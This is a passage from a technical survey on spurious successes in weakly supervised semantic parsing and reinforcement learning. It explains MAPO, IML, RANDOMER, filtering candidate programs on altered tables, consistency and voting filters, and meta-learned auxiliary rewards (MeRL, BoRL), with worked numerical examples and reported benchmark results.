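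The split alone would not help much early in training, because the buffer's part is weighted by the total probability the policy gives the saved programs, here 0.001. MAPO therefore sets a minimum weight. With a minimum of 0.1, the saved programs would count a hundred times as much. This biases the gradient until the policy gives the buffer more probability than the minimum. Liang and colleagues found that the minimum applied to hardly any questions by the end of training.

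MAPO needed both systematic search and the minimum weight to perform well. With them, it answered 42.3% of validation questions correctly on WikiTableQuestions and 72.2% on WikiSQL. Removing either one reduced accuracy to below 10% on both benchmarks. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, also stayed below 10%, because most of its early samples earned no reward.

MAPO assumes that a saved trajectory will earn the same reward every time, which is true of a program run on a fixed table but not of a robot pushing a box that may slip. It also assumes that the agent will meet the same contexts again and that a search can cover a useful part of the space of possible trajectories. An interpreter narrowed the semantic parser's search by ruling out invalid steps, and on WikiTableQuestions, rules pruned it further. A language model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning has far too many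 possible continuations for this kind of search.

### Spreading probability or settling on a few successes

Once the buffer contains several successes for a question, the training objective determines how much attention each one gets. Agarwal and colleagues compare objectives in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

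$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The order matters because $p$ weights each difference. Let $\pi^*$ be a target policy that gives every success the same probability and every failure almost none. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$ is large if the policy $\pi$ neglects even one success. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ is large if $\pi$ produces failures, but neglecting a success adds little to it.

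Suppose the agent can write only four programs for the medal-table question: the three that return "USA" and one that returns a wrong nation. The table compares a broad policy, which tries all the successful programs but often fails, with a narrow one, which nearly always uses the gold column.

| | Silver | Gold | Rank | Wrong nation | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ |
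|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target $\pi^*$ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad policy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.09 |
| Narrow policy | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.99 |

$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$ favours the broad policy, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ favours the narrow one. The narrow policy succeeds 99% of the time in training, but almost always with a spurious program. A policy that matched the target exactly would have a divergence of 0 in both directions, so the choice of direction matters when the network can't match the target or hasn't yet.

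Iterative maximum likelihood (IML), which trains equally on every success found so far, corresponds to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$. Maximising expected return, with a bonus for keeping the policy random, corresponds to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Without that bonus, the policy can converge on the successes to which it already gives the most probability.

Agarwal and colleagues reasoned that the broad direction would be better for collecting programs and the narrow one for training on them. Their measurements supported the first claim. IML generally found many more successful programs per question than MAPO, especially on WikiSQL, and it reduced the share of questions without any successful program by a few percent. They then combined the two in a method called MAPOX, which puts all the successful programs found while training with IML and with MAPO into the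 memory buffer and runs MAPO from there.

MAPOX raised average test accuracy over five runs from 42.9% to 43.3% on WikiTableQuestions and from 72.4% to 74.2% on WikiSQL. The standard deviation between runs was about half a point, so the WikiSQL gain is clear but the WikiTableQuestions gain could be noise. The gain may be smaller on WikiTableQuestions because the original MAPO search tried 50 times as many programs per question there as on WikiSQL, which would have left IML less to add.

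### How language models lose rare solutions

A language model that already succeeds sometimes can lose successes through training. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, trace part of this loss to the limited size of GRPO's groups. Suppose a response to some prompt is correct with probability $p$, and belongs to a rare kind of correct response with probability $r$. The chance that a group of $N$ responses produces an update but contains no rare solution is

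$$(1-r)^N - (p-r)^N - (1-p)^N.$$

The first term is the chance that the group has no rare solution, and the other two subtract the chances that every response is correct or every response is wrong. For $p = 0.5$ and $r = 0.02$, the result is 48% with two responses, 84% with eight, 52% with 32 and 8% with 128. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare solution, but groups of intermediate size often reinforce only the common solutions. Because probabilities must add up to 1, rare solutions can then become rarer even as the total probability of a correct answer rises.

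Plyusov and colleagues first confirmed this in a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on mathematics problems. They measured pass@1, the accuracy of a single response, and pass@256, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. A drop in pass@256 suggests the model has lost solutions it could once find.

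Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1 - s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the fraction of correct responses and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the effect. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a group with seven correct responses out of eight keeps 35% of its usual weight, and a group with one keeps 94%. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Responses per prompt | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
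|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

With eight responses per prompt, GRPO more than tripled pass@1 but left pass@256 below the untrained model's level. F-GRPO restored pass@256 to about that level and also improved pass@1. Pass@256 on mathematics rose in all nine combinations of three models and three training algorithms, by 3.9 points on average.

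Lowering the learning rate recovered 5.1 points of pass@256, compared with 6.2 for F-GRPO, which weakens the case for F-GRPO's new weighting. On tasks unlike the training problems, the lower learning rate helped much less than F-GRPO (57.9% against 63.3%), but the untrained model still scored well above both, at 70.7%.

Pass@256 can also drop without the model losing alternative solutions to the same problem. Plyusov and colleagues trained models on mazes in which only one path counted as correct, and pass@k still fell during training, so the models must have lost the ability to solve some mazes at all. F-GRPO reduced this loss too, but it can't help with a prompt on which every response fails, because it only rescales advantages, and in that case they are all 0.

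### More successes, more spurious ones

Search and memory select trajectories by their reward, so they collect spurious successes along with intended ones. Suppose a search finds the intended program for a question and one spurious program. If the objective weights them equally, half of the training on that question goes to the intended program. If a longer search adds eight more spurious programs, that share falls to a tenth. On another question, though, a short search may find only a spurious program, so training can only reinforce the wrong method. A longer search might find the intended one.

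The results for IML reflect this trade-off. Although it finds more successful programs than MAPO, it reached only 36.8% on the WikiTableQuestions validation set in the experiments of Liang and colleagues, against 42.3% for MAPO. They attribute its weakness to spurious programs. IML gives every saved program the same weight, whereas MAPO weights each one by its current probability. If the policy has learned from other questions that "silver" refers to the silver column, MAPO will favour the program that uses it. But if the policy has come to prefer the gold column, MAPO will reinforce that preference instead. (Other objectives try to discount spurious programs more deliberately.)

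Wider search is safer when the reward is harder to earn by accident. Agarwal and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies disagreed about IML. IML had outperformed expected-return training on a task where each program had to reproduce several input-output examples, but did worse on semantic parsing, where a program had to return only one right answer. A program that passes several checks is less likely to have passed by luck, so IML's equal weighting does less harm.

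## Choosing among behaviours that earn the same reward

A search may find several programs that return the right answer to a question. Because they all earn the same reward, the training objective determines how much weight each one gets. The usual objectives favour those that the policy already produces most often.

### How each objective weights the successes

For one question, let $A^+$ be the set of $n$ successful programs found so far, $\pi(a)$ the probability the policy gives program $a$, and $P$ the sum of $\pi(a)$ over $A^+$. Training on expected return maximises $P$. Maximum marginal likelihood (MML), the traditional objective for learning semantic parsers from answers, maximises $\log P$. Iterative maximum likelihood (IML) maximises the average of $\log \pi(a)$ over $A^+$.

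The gradients of these objectives all have the form

$$\nabla J = \sum_{a \in A^+} q(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a).$$

A step along $\nabla \log \pi(a)$ makes program $a$ more probable, and the gradient weight $q(a)$ sets the size of that step. For expected return, $q(a) = \pi(a)$, because $\nabla \pi(a) = \pi(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)$. Taking the logarithm of $P$ divides its gradient by $P$, so for MML, $q(a) = \pi(a)/P$. For IML, $q(a) = 1/n$.

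Suppose for the medal-table question the policy assigns a probability of 0.05 to the correct silver program, 0.40 to the spurious gold program, 0.05 to the spurious rank program, and 0.50 in total to programs that fail.

| Objective | Weight on silver (correct) | Weight on gold | Weight on rank | Gold-to-silver ratio after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
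| MML | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 11.4 |
| IML | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 5.6 |

The last column assumes a simple policy that stores a separate score for each program and makes the program's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The gold program starts out 8 times as probable as the silver one. A gradient step of size 1 increases this ratio under expected return and MML, although both programs earn the same reward, and decreases it under equal weighting.

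Expected return and MML divide a question's weight among its programs in the same proportions, but the question's total weight is $P$, the policy's probability of success, under expected return and always 1 under MML. If the policy succeeds on one question half the time and on another once in a thousand attempts, expected return gives the first question 500 times as much weight, while MML gives both the same weight. Equal weighting matters most at the start of training, when the policy fails on nearly every question.

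### Why early successes pull ahead

*From Language to Programs* (Guu, Pasupat and colleagues, 2017) describes two feedback loops that favour whichever successful program the policy finds first. In one, an algorithm that samples from the current policy mostly finds programs that are already probable, and reinforcing them makes the others even harder to find. GRPO can lose a language model's rare solutions in the same way.

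The other loop works through the gradient weights, and it would remain even if the search found every program. If a spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it gets about 99% of their combined weight. A larger learning rate doesn't help, because it multiplies both programs' updates by the same factor.

Early in training, a policy is usually more likely to sample a spurious program than a correct one, because there are more spurious programs and they are often shorter. In one example from Guu and colleagues, a man in a yellow hat moves to the left of a woman in blue. The correct program uses six tokens to refer to the hat, the blue shirt and the relation between the two people. A spurious program uses four tokens to move whoever has a red shirt to position 1, which happens to produce the same scene. If an untrained policy chose each token at random from ten options, the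 spurious program would be 100 times as probable. Training on it would teach the policy that "the man in the yellow hat" means the person in the red shirt.

### Randomised search and flatter weights

Guu and colleagues propose a remedy for each loop. The first modifies beam search, a standard way of exploring programs. At each step, ordinary beam search extends each kept partial program with every possible next token, then keeps the $B$ most probable results. Even if one program has nearly all the probability, beam search explores $B-1$ others, whereas repeated sampling would mostly return the same program. But beam search always drops the least probable partial programs.

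Randomised beam search fills the $B$ places in the beam one at a time. With probability $\varepsilon$ it picks a random partial program from those that remain, and otherwise it picks the most probable one. An improbable program therefore has some chance of staying in the beam until the search ends.

The second remedy flattens the gradient weights. It raises each MML weight to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

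$$q_\beta(a) = \frac{q_{\text{MML}}(a)^\beta}{\sum_{a' \in A^+} q_{\text{MML}}(a')^\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is MML, and with $\beta = 0$ every success gets the same weight, as in IML. In the medal table example, setting $\beta = 0.25$ changes the MML weights from 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.56, 0.95 and 0.56, which rescale to about 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27. The gold program still gets the most weight, but its lead over the silver program in the simple policy above now shrinks from 8 to 6.8.

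They tested the combination, called RANDOMER, on the SCONE benchmark. Each example gives a starting scene and five sentences describing successive changes, and the parser must write a program that produces the right final scene. The sentences are about beakers of coloured chemicals in the Alchemy domain, a row of shapes in Tangrams, and people on a stage with coloured shirts and hats in Scene. Each domain has roughly 3,700 training examples and 900 test examples. The researchers found at least 1,600 successful programs per example on average, almost all spurious.

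The table shows the percentage of test examples with the right scene after all five sentences. Each figure is the median of five training runs, and the randomised searches use $\varepsilon = 0.15$.

| Search | Gradient weights | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $B = 32$ | MML | 23.2 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary, $B = 128$ | MML | 46.4 | 28.6 | 13.9 |
| Randomised, $B = 32$ | Expected return | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
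| Randomised, $B = 32$ | MML ($\beta = 1$) | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Randomised, $B = 32$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | 48.9 | 29.0 | 29.7 |
| Randomised, $B = 32$ | $\beta = 0$ | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

Randomising the search helped in every domain, and it helped more than making an ordinary beam four times as wide. The evidence for flatter weights is much weaker. Equal weighting gained 9 points in Scene but lost 11 in Tangrams. In Alchemy it barely changed final accuracy, although training reached a good level in half the time.

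With settings chosen on validation data, RANDOMER scored 52.9% in Alchemy, 37.1% in Tangrams and 46.2% in Scene, compared with 47.3%, 32.2% and 32.5% for MML with ordinary beam search. Flatter weights did not contribute to the gains in Alchemy and Tangrams, because the chosen value of $\beta$ was 1 in both. In Scene it was 0, but RANDOMER also used a different summary of the partly built program as input to the network. That change alone had raised the median accuracy of MML in Scene from 33.5% to 43.1%.

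Expected return did very badly in this comparison, but Liang and colleagues found that MAPO, which maximises expected return, ended up more accurate than MML, although MML learned faster. The two results are compatible because MAPO's memory and minimum weight already keep the policy learning from questions on which it rarely succeeds, which is the main benefit of MML. MML weights all questions equally, which may even be a drawback once training is under way, because a question gets full weight even if the search has found only spurious programs for it.

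### When flatter weights help the wrong programs

Flattening raises the weight of every improbable successful program, correct or not. In the medal-table example, the rank program gains exactly as much weight as the silver one. Flattening also lowers the weight of a correct program that already has the highest weight. If the silver program had an MML weight of 0.8, equal weighting would cut it to 0.33.

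Guu and colleagues rely on other training examples to separate correct programs from spurious ones. Correct programs use the same function for a yellow hat in every sentence that mentions one, whereas spurious programs tend to differ from one example to the next. Updates for correct programs then add up, while those for spurious programs partly cancel out. Equal weighting can therefore work, but it depends on spurious programs having no consistent pattern. That condition fails in tables that rank nations by gold medals, where reading "silver" as "gold" succeeds repeatedly.

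In a similar case from their experiments, the parser trained with ordinary beam search and MML learned to refer to people in Scene only by position on the stage, never by the colours in the sentence. On one training example it gave 89% of its probability to a single spurious program. RANDOMER earned less reward on the same example but spread its probability over several successful programs, including correct ones. At test time it could also refer to people by colour.

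Wang, Lapata and Titov (2021), in *Learning from Executions for Semantic Parsing*, got better results by making the weights more concentrated. They gave their parser correct programs for 30% of the training sentences and neither programs nor answers for the rest. On the unlabelled sentences, a program earned a reward of 1 if it ran and returned a non-empty result. Their method, Sparse MML, gives a weight of exactly zero to any program less than about 37% as probable as the most probable one. Average accuracy across the eight domains of the Overnight benchmark was 68.5% with the labelled sentences alone, 68.9% with MML over the programs that beam search found, 70.3% with training on only the most probable successful program, and 72.7% with Sparse MML.

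These results fit those from SCONE if the right choice depends on how far one can trust the current policy. Wang and colleagues first trained their parser on correct programs, so its most probable program was often a good guess. Guu and colleagues started from random parameters, where the most probable program is often just a short one. They suggest starting with a low $\beta$ and raising it towards 1 as the policy improves. In the medal-table example, Sparse MML would put all the weight on the gold program.

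The weights depend only on the reward and the policy's own probabilities, so no setting of them can identify the correct program. Identifying it requires further evidence, such as a learned ranking of the successful programs or a test on which those programs give different results.

### Running programs on altered tables

A spurious program that returns the right answer on one table will usually return a wrong one when the table changes. If China's silver count is raised from 11 to 13, as in the earlier example, only the silver program changes its answer to "CHN". A person answering the original question on the altered table will also say China, which rules out both spurious programs.

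Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, automated this for WikiTableQuestions. They found every program up to a certain size that gave the right answer, about 25,000 per question on average. For each question, they generated 30 altered tables by redrawing the cells within each column, and grouped programs whose answers matched on all 30. This left an average of 1,237 groups per question.

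Asking people about all 30 tables would cost too much, so the method picks the five whose answers should be most informative. Let $Q$ be the set of groups, and let $F_t$ be the subset that gives the results $t$ on the chosen tables. If every group is equally likely to be the correct one, the expected uncertainty after people have answered is

$$H = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_t |F_t| \log_2 |F_t|.$$

For three medal-table programs, the uncertainty starts at $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. The altered table above puts silver in one subset and gold and rank in another, which leaves $\frac{1}{3}(1 \times 0 + 2 \times 1) \approx 0.67$ bits on average. Some uncertainty remains because the answer, which the algorithm does not yet have, could be "USA", and two programs would then survive. If Great Britain's gold count also rises from 9 to 11, the three programs return "CHN", "GBR" and "USA", so any of these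 answers leaves only one program.

Pasupat and Liang tested the filter on 252 questions for which they had written the correct program by hand. With perfect answers on the five chosen tables, it removed 98.3% of the spurious programs. It narrowed the candidates to a single group for 32.7% of the questions, compared with 22.6% when they chose the five tables at random.

Answers from crowd workers were less reliable. They contradicted every candidate on 11.3% of the questions and eliminated the correct group on 9%. Some workers made mistakes, some interpreted the question differently on the new table, and some altered tables made no sense, such as those in which a person died before being born. On the remaining questions, the filter removed 92.1% of spurious programs. Allowing each program one disagreement reduced the share of questions left with no candidates to 3%, but the filter then removed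 only 78% of spurious programs. These figures measure only the filtering, because Pasupat and Liang didn't train a parser on the surviving programs.

Pasupat and Liang kept sorted columns sorted when they altered the tables, which also limits what the filter can detect. In the medal table, the rank and gold columns are both sorted, so the nation in the top row would have the best rank and the most gold medals (or tie for the most) in every altered version. This does no harm for the question about silver, because both programs are wrong. If the question were about gold medals, the spurious program that uses the rank could pass every test.

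### Reusing one sentence with several images

Some datasets already contain the extra tests. Natural Language for Visual Reasoning (NLVR) pairs each sentence with four images of coloured shapes and labels the sentence true or false for each image, so a random program is right on a single image about half the time. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues, 2017) rewards a program only if it is right on all four images, which reduces a random program's chance of earning the reward to about one in 16.

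Their full system reached 85.7% accuracy on the development set. Its consistency, the share of sentences for which it was right on all four images, was 67.4%. When they trained the same system with a separate reward for each image, accuracy fell to 58.2%, barely above the 55.3% from always answering "true", and consistency to 11.2%.

The stricter reward is also sparser, and without further help the parser never got started. The researchers reimplemented RANDOMER with the four-image reward and random initial parameters, and it reached only 53.2% accuracy and 7.1% consistency. (In their full system, randomising the beam search brought no improvement, and flatter weights helped slightly.)

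They solved the problem by replacing specific words with categories, so that "There are exactly 3 yellow squares touching the wall" and "There are at least 2 blue circles touching the wall" become the same abstract sentence. They wrote programs for 106 abstract sentences by hand, filled in the categories to generate 6,158 training pairs, and trained the parser on those before any reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a cache recorded which abstract programs had earned the most reward across all sentences of the same form, and the search tried those again. This favours programs that succeed on many sentences over programs that succeed on one by luck. The method requires a small, closed vocabulary that someone can sort into categories.

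Testing a program on four images helps rule out wrong programs only to the extent that the images differ. The figure of one in 16 assumes that a program is equally likely to return "true" or "false" for each image, independently of the others. But a program that only checks whether the image contains any object will return "true" every time, so it earns the reward for every sentence that is true of all four images.

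### Rewarding consistent readings of a phrase

Other sentences can help identify the correct program without any new labels. "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object" share a phrase, which their correct programs should represent in the same way. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021), in *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, rewarded this consistency on NLVR.

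For each program, their method first works out which parts come from the shared phrase, using the parser's attention weights, which indicate how much each word influenced each part. It then compares those parts with the corresponding parts of successful programs for the related sentence. If $x'$ is the related sentence, the extra reward for program $a$ is

$$C(a) = \sum_{a'} \tilde\pi(a' \mid x')\,S(a, a').$$

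The sum is over the successful programs $a'$ that the parser finds for $x'$, and $\tilde\pi$ is the parser's probability for each program, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. $S$ measures the overlap between the two sets of parts, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose the correct program for the first sentence uses the parts "yellow", "above" and "black" for the phrase, and a spurious one uses only "yellow". The overlap between the two sets is 0.5. If the parser gives 70% of its probability for the related sentence to a program with all three parts and 30% to one with only "yellow", the correct program earns an extra $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$, and the spurious one earns $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.65$. If the percentages are swapped, the correct program earns 0.65 and the spurious one 0.85. A consistency reward therefore strengthens whichever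 reading the parser already gives more probability across related sentences, and it can't correct a mistake that the parser makes in all of them.

The method also assumes that correct programs treat a shared phrase the same way. This was often untrue in the programming language that earlier work on NLVR used. "Items of at least two different colors" required one function when the sentence was about the whole image and another when it was about a box, so the reward would have penalised correct programs. Gupta and colleagues redesigned the language so that the same function worked in both contexts.

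Most of their improvement came from the redesign, which raised consistency on the public test set from 61.3% to 69.6%. The reward added another 1.4 points. On the hidden test set, the two together raised consistency from 64.3% to 74.0%. The reward's value seems to depend on the rest of the system. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (Lee, Kim and Jung, 2023) reports later experiments with a wider search, in which average test consistency was 74.0% with the new language alone and 72.5% with the reward added.

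### Voting on what the program should return

Lee and colleagues propose a filter that runs programs on new inputs, as Pasupat and Liang did, but replaces the human answers with a majority vote among the programs. For each NLVR sentence, the filter collects the successful programs and runs them on about 80 images that accompany similarly worded training sentences. It treats the most common result for each image as correct, and removes programs that agree with the majority on fewer than 80% of the images.

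Voting works if the correct programs agree with each other and the spurious ones give different wrong answers. On the version of the medal table in which China has 13 silver medals, however, the spurious gold and rank programs both return "USA" and outvote the correct silver program. A human answer for this table would have eliminated both spurious programs.

On NLVR, the filter raised average test consistency from 74.0% to 75.2%. On WikiTableQuestions, where the method also has to translate column names from one table to another, test accuracy rose from 44.4% to 44.8% and development accuracy stayed at 43.2%. The gain on NLVR depended partly on a hand-made word list, which the filter used to give more votes to programs containing functions associated with the sentence. Without that weighting, test consistency was 74.1%, almost the same as with no filter, although the unweighted vote did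 as well as the weighted one on the development set. Weighting the votes by the parser's own probabilities reduced test consistency to 72.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that this reinforced spurious programs that were already probable, much like the feedback loop in MML.

The vote also needs a large pool of candidates. When Lee and colleagues first added the filter without widening the search, performance fell. Even with a large pool, the vote can favour a wrong reading. For "There are 2 black blocks", the majority favoured "at least 2" over "exactly 2", which Lee and colleagues regard as the correct reading. A program that only checked whether the boxes contained any object also got a perfect score. Goldman and colleagues had counted "exactly 2" as the mistake in such sentences from the same dataset, so the correct program is not always clear even to people.

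Lee and colleagues tested the filter by hand-labelling candidate programs from the last round of search, when the parser was already good, for 30 training sentences. At a threshold of 0.8, more than 99% of the programs the filter removed were spurious, but it caught only 40% of the spurious ones. Requiring full agreement with the majority raised the share caught to 82% with almost no loss of precision, yet the parser trained with this stricter filter did worse. They attribute this to the strict filter discarding, earlier in training, too many correct programs that the parser needed to find better ones later.

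## Learning an auxiliary reward from held-out performance

Agarwal and colleagues look at what a policy learns from a successful program, whereas the methods that use altered tables and votes run the program on new inputs. A policy should do well on new tables if it was trained on programs that read the right column, and should often fail if those programs read the wrong one. If two rewards rank the successes in a training set differently, the better ranking should therefore lead to more success on held-out contexts. They hypothesise that searching for the reward with the best held-out performance will produce one that discounts spurious successes, without anyone labelling programs as correct.

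The maze agents described earlier support half of this argument, since the one that also learned from spurious trajectories did much worse in new mazes. The converse, that a reward which raises held-out performance does so by discouraging spurious trajectories, is less certain. The reward might help for another reason, such as favouring programs that are easier to learn.

### A reward that ranks only successes

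The auxiliary reward multiplies the original reward $R$, which is 0 or 1, by a weighted sum of features of the trajectory:

$$R_\phi(a \mid x) = R(a \mid x)\sum_i \phi_i f_i(a, x).$$

A failed trajectory earns 0 regardless of its features, so the weights $\phi$ only have to rank the successes. For questions about tables, Agarwal and colleagues wrote 11 features that measure, among other things, how many of the question's names, numbers and dates the program uses, how well its columns match the question's words, and how many expressions it contains. A policy that writes a program token by token has limited access to such properties of the whole program.

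### How MeRL learns the weights

Meta Reward-Learning (MeRL) trains the policy's parameters $\theta$ and the reward weights $\phi$ together. It keeps one buffer of successful trajectories for the training contexts, $B_{\text{train}}$, and another for the validation contexts, $B_{\text{val}}$. In each round, MeRL runs the current policy on a batch of contexts from both sets and adds any new successful trajectories to the buffers.

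The inner update then improves the policy on the training contexts, using the auxiliary reward:

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta O_{\text{train}}, \qquad O_{\text{train}} = \sum_{x}\sum_{a \in B_{\text{train}}(x)} R_\phi(a \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learning rate, and the full objective also has a bonus for keeping the policy random. The outer update measures the new policy on the validation contexts with the original reward:

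$$O_{\text{val}} = \sum_{x}\sum_{a \in B_{\text{val}}(x)} R(a \mid x)\,\pi_{\theta'}(a \mid x).$$

The weights $\phi$ don't appear in $O_{\text{val}}$, but they influenced the step from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The chain rule therefore gives the effect of a small change in each weight on validation performance:

$$\nabla_\phi O_{\text{val}} = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \phi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta'} O_{\text{val}}.$$

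MeRL moves $\phi$ a small step in this direction, keeps $\theta'$ as the new policy, and starts the next round.

The validation buffer makes this calculation possible because the probability of a program already in the buffer changes smoothly with the policy's parameters, whereas a newly written program either succeeds or fails, which gives no gradient. The validation questions also come without correct programs, so Agarwal and colleagues fill the buffer with successful programs found by policies trained on the original reward.

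### One update in numbers

Suppose a policy can write only two programs for the medal-table question, one that uses the column named in the question (silver) and one that uses the gold column. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the probability of the silver program, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, in every context. At the start $p = 0.2$, so the policy usually writes the spurious gold program. The auxiliary reward is $\phi_1$ for the silver program and $\phi_2$ for the gold one, and both weights start at 1.

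On the training table both programs succeed, so $O_{\text{train}} = p\,\phi_1 + (1-p)\,\phi_2$. The slope of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p) = 0.16$. With $\alpha = 1$, the inner update is

$$\theta' = \theta + 0.16\,(\phi_1 - \phi_2).$$

The weights are equal, so the policy doesn't change. But the formula shows that raising $\phi_1$ by a small amount would have raised $\theta'$ by 0.16 times that amount, and raising $\phi_2$ by the same amount would have lowered $\theta'$ by as much.

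In the validation table, China has 13 silver medals, so only the silver program succeeds and $O_{\text{val}} = p$. Its slope with respect to $\theta'$ is again 0.16. The gradient is therefore $0.16 \times 0.16 = 0.0256$ for $\phi_1$ and $-0.0256$ for $\phi_2$. With an outer learning rate of 10, the weights become 1.256 and 0.744. In the next round, the inner update raises $\theta$ by $0.16 \times 0.512 \approx 0.082$, which increases the probability of the silver program from 0.20 to 0.213.

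The result depends on which programs the validation buffer contains:

| Programs in the validation buffer | New $\phi_1$ (silver) | New $\phi_2$ (gold) |
|---|---|---|
| Silver only | 1.256 | 0.744 |
| Silver and gold | 1 | 1 |
| Gold only | 0.744 | 1.256 |

If both programs succeed on the validation table and the buffer holds both, their probabilities add up to 1 under any policy, so there is no gradient. If both succeed but the search has found only the gold program, the update strengthens the wrong preference.

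### Searching for the weights with Bayesian optimisation

Agarwal and colleagues tested an alternative, Bayesian Optimization Reward-Learning (BoRL), that does not differentiate through the policy update. BoRL picks a set of weights, keeps only the trajectories in the training buffer that these weights rank highest, trains a policy on them for a fixed number of steps, and records the policy's validation accuracy. It then uses a statistical model fitted to all the results so far to choose the next weights to try.

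BoRL can optimise validation accuracy directly instead of a smooth substitute, and it searches the whole range of weights, whereas MeRL only makes local improvements. However, BoRL keeps the reward fixed throughout each training run and needs a new run for every trial. Agarwal and colleagues used 384 trials for WikiSQL, 512 for WikiTableQuestions and 2,064 for the mazes. MeRL needs much less computation and can change the reward as the policy improves.

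### Results in the mazes

In the mazes described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues also trained one agent with BoRL and one with MeRL, both on the same mixture of instructed and spurious paths. Both agents also reached about 100% accuracy in training. The table shows average accuracy over five runs on the 60 validation mazes and on 300 new ones.

| Training signal | Validation (%) | Test (%) |
|---|---|---|
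| Original reward, with spurious paths | 73.0 | 69.8 |
| The same, with BoRL | 75.3 | 72.3 |
| The same, with MeRL | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| Instructed paths only | 95.7 | 92.6 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that MeRL can "bridge the gap" between the underspecified reward and the instructed paths. On the test mazes, MeRL closed 4.7 points of the 22.8-point gap, or about a fifth, and BoRL closed about a ninth. The standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 points, so MeRL's gain over the original reward is fairly clear, but its lead over BoRL could be due to chance.

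MeRL gained 10 percentage points on the validation mazes, more than twice its gain on the test mazes. That is only six of the 60 validation mazes, so part of the learned preference probably suits the validation mazes rather than the task in general. BoRL gained about the same on both sets.

### Results on questions about tables

On the two semantic parsing benchmarks, MeRL and BoRL started from the larger collection of programs gathered by MAPOX. Comparing them with MAPOX therefore isolates the effect of the learned reward, whereas comparing them with plain MAPO also includes the effect of better exploration.

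| Method | WikiTableQuestions, test (%) | WikiSQL, test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAPO | 42.9 | 72.4 |
| MAPOX | 43.3 | 74.2 |
| MAPOX with BoRL | 43.8 | 74.2 |
| MAPOX with MeRL | 44.1 | 74.8 |

MeRL improved on MAPO by 1.2 points on WikiTableQuestions and 2.4 on WikiSQL. The learned reward accounts for 0.8 and 0.6 of those points, respectively, and exploration accounts for the rest. The gains are small, but the standard deviation between runs was only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Unlike in the mazes, the gains were slightly larger on the test questions than on the validation questions. A likely reason is that the validation sets are much larger here, while the reward has only 11 features.

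One could use the same features more simply, by training a policy as usual and re-ranking its candidate programs at test time. Agarwal and colleagues fitted such a re-ranker to the validation set of WikiTableQuestions. It lowered test accuracy by 3.0 points when it used only the features and raised it by 0.2 points when it also used the policy's probabilities. Re-ranking is harder than providing an auxiliary reward because the right answer is unknown at test time, so the re-ranker has to separate right from wrong answers as well as correct from spurious programs. The auxiliary reward only needs to make the second distinction, because the original reward already filters out wrong answers during training.

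A few example programs suggest that the learned reward discounts spurious successes as intended. For "What tree is the most dense in India?", the policy trained with MAPO picked the densest tree in the whole table, which happened to grow in India. The policy trained with MeRL first selected the rows for India. This fits the features, which favour programs that use the names in the question. Agarwal and colleagues don't report how often the learned reward ranks the correct program first, so we can't tell from these examples how much of the accuracy gain comes from avoiding spurious programs.

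### What the validation set cannot expose

MeRL can learn to discount a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on some validation contexts. In CoinRun, if the coin were at the right-hand end of every held-out level, performance on those levels would give no reason to prefer a reward for going for the coin over a reward for moving right.

A similar problem could arise in language models. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of policies, and suggests that training may change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies. In a simplified mathematical version, reinforcement learning should favour the policy with the highest expected reward on the training tasks. If so, validation tasks from the same source would also favour that policy, even if another would do better in deployment.

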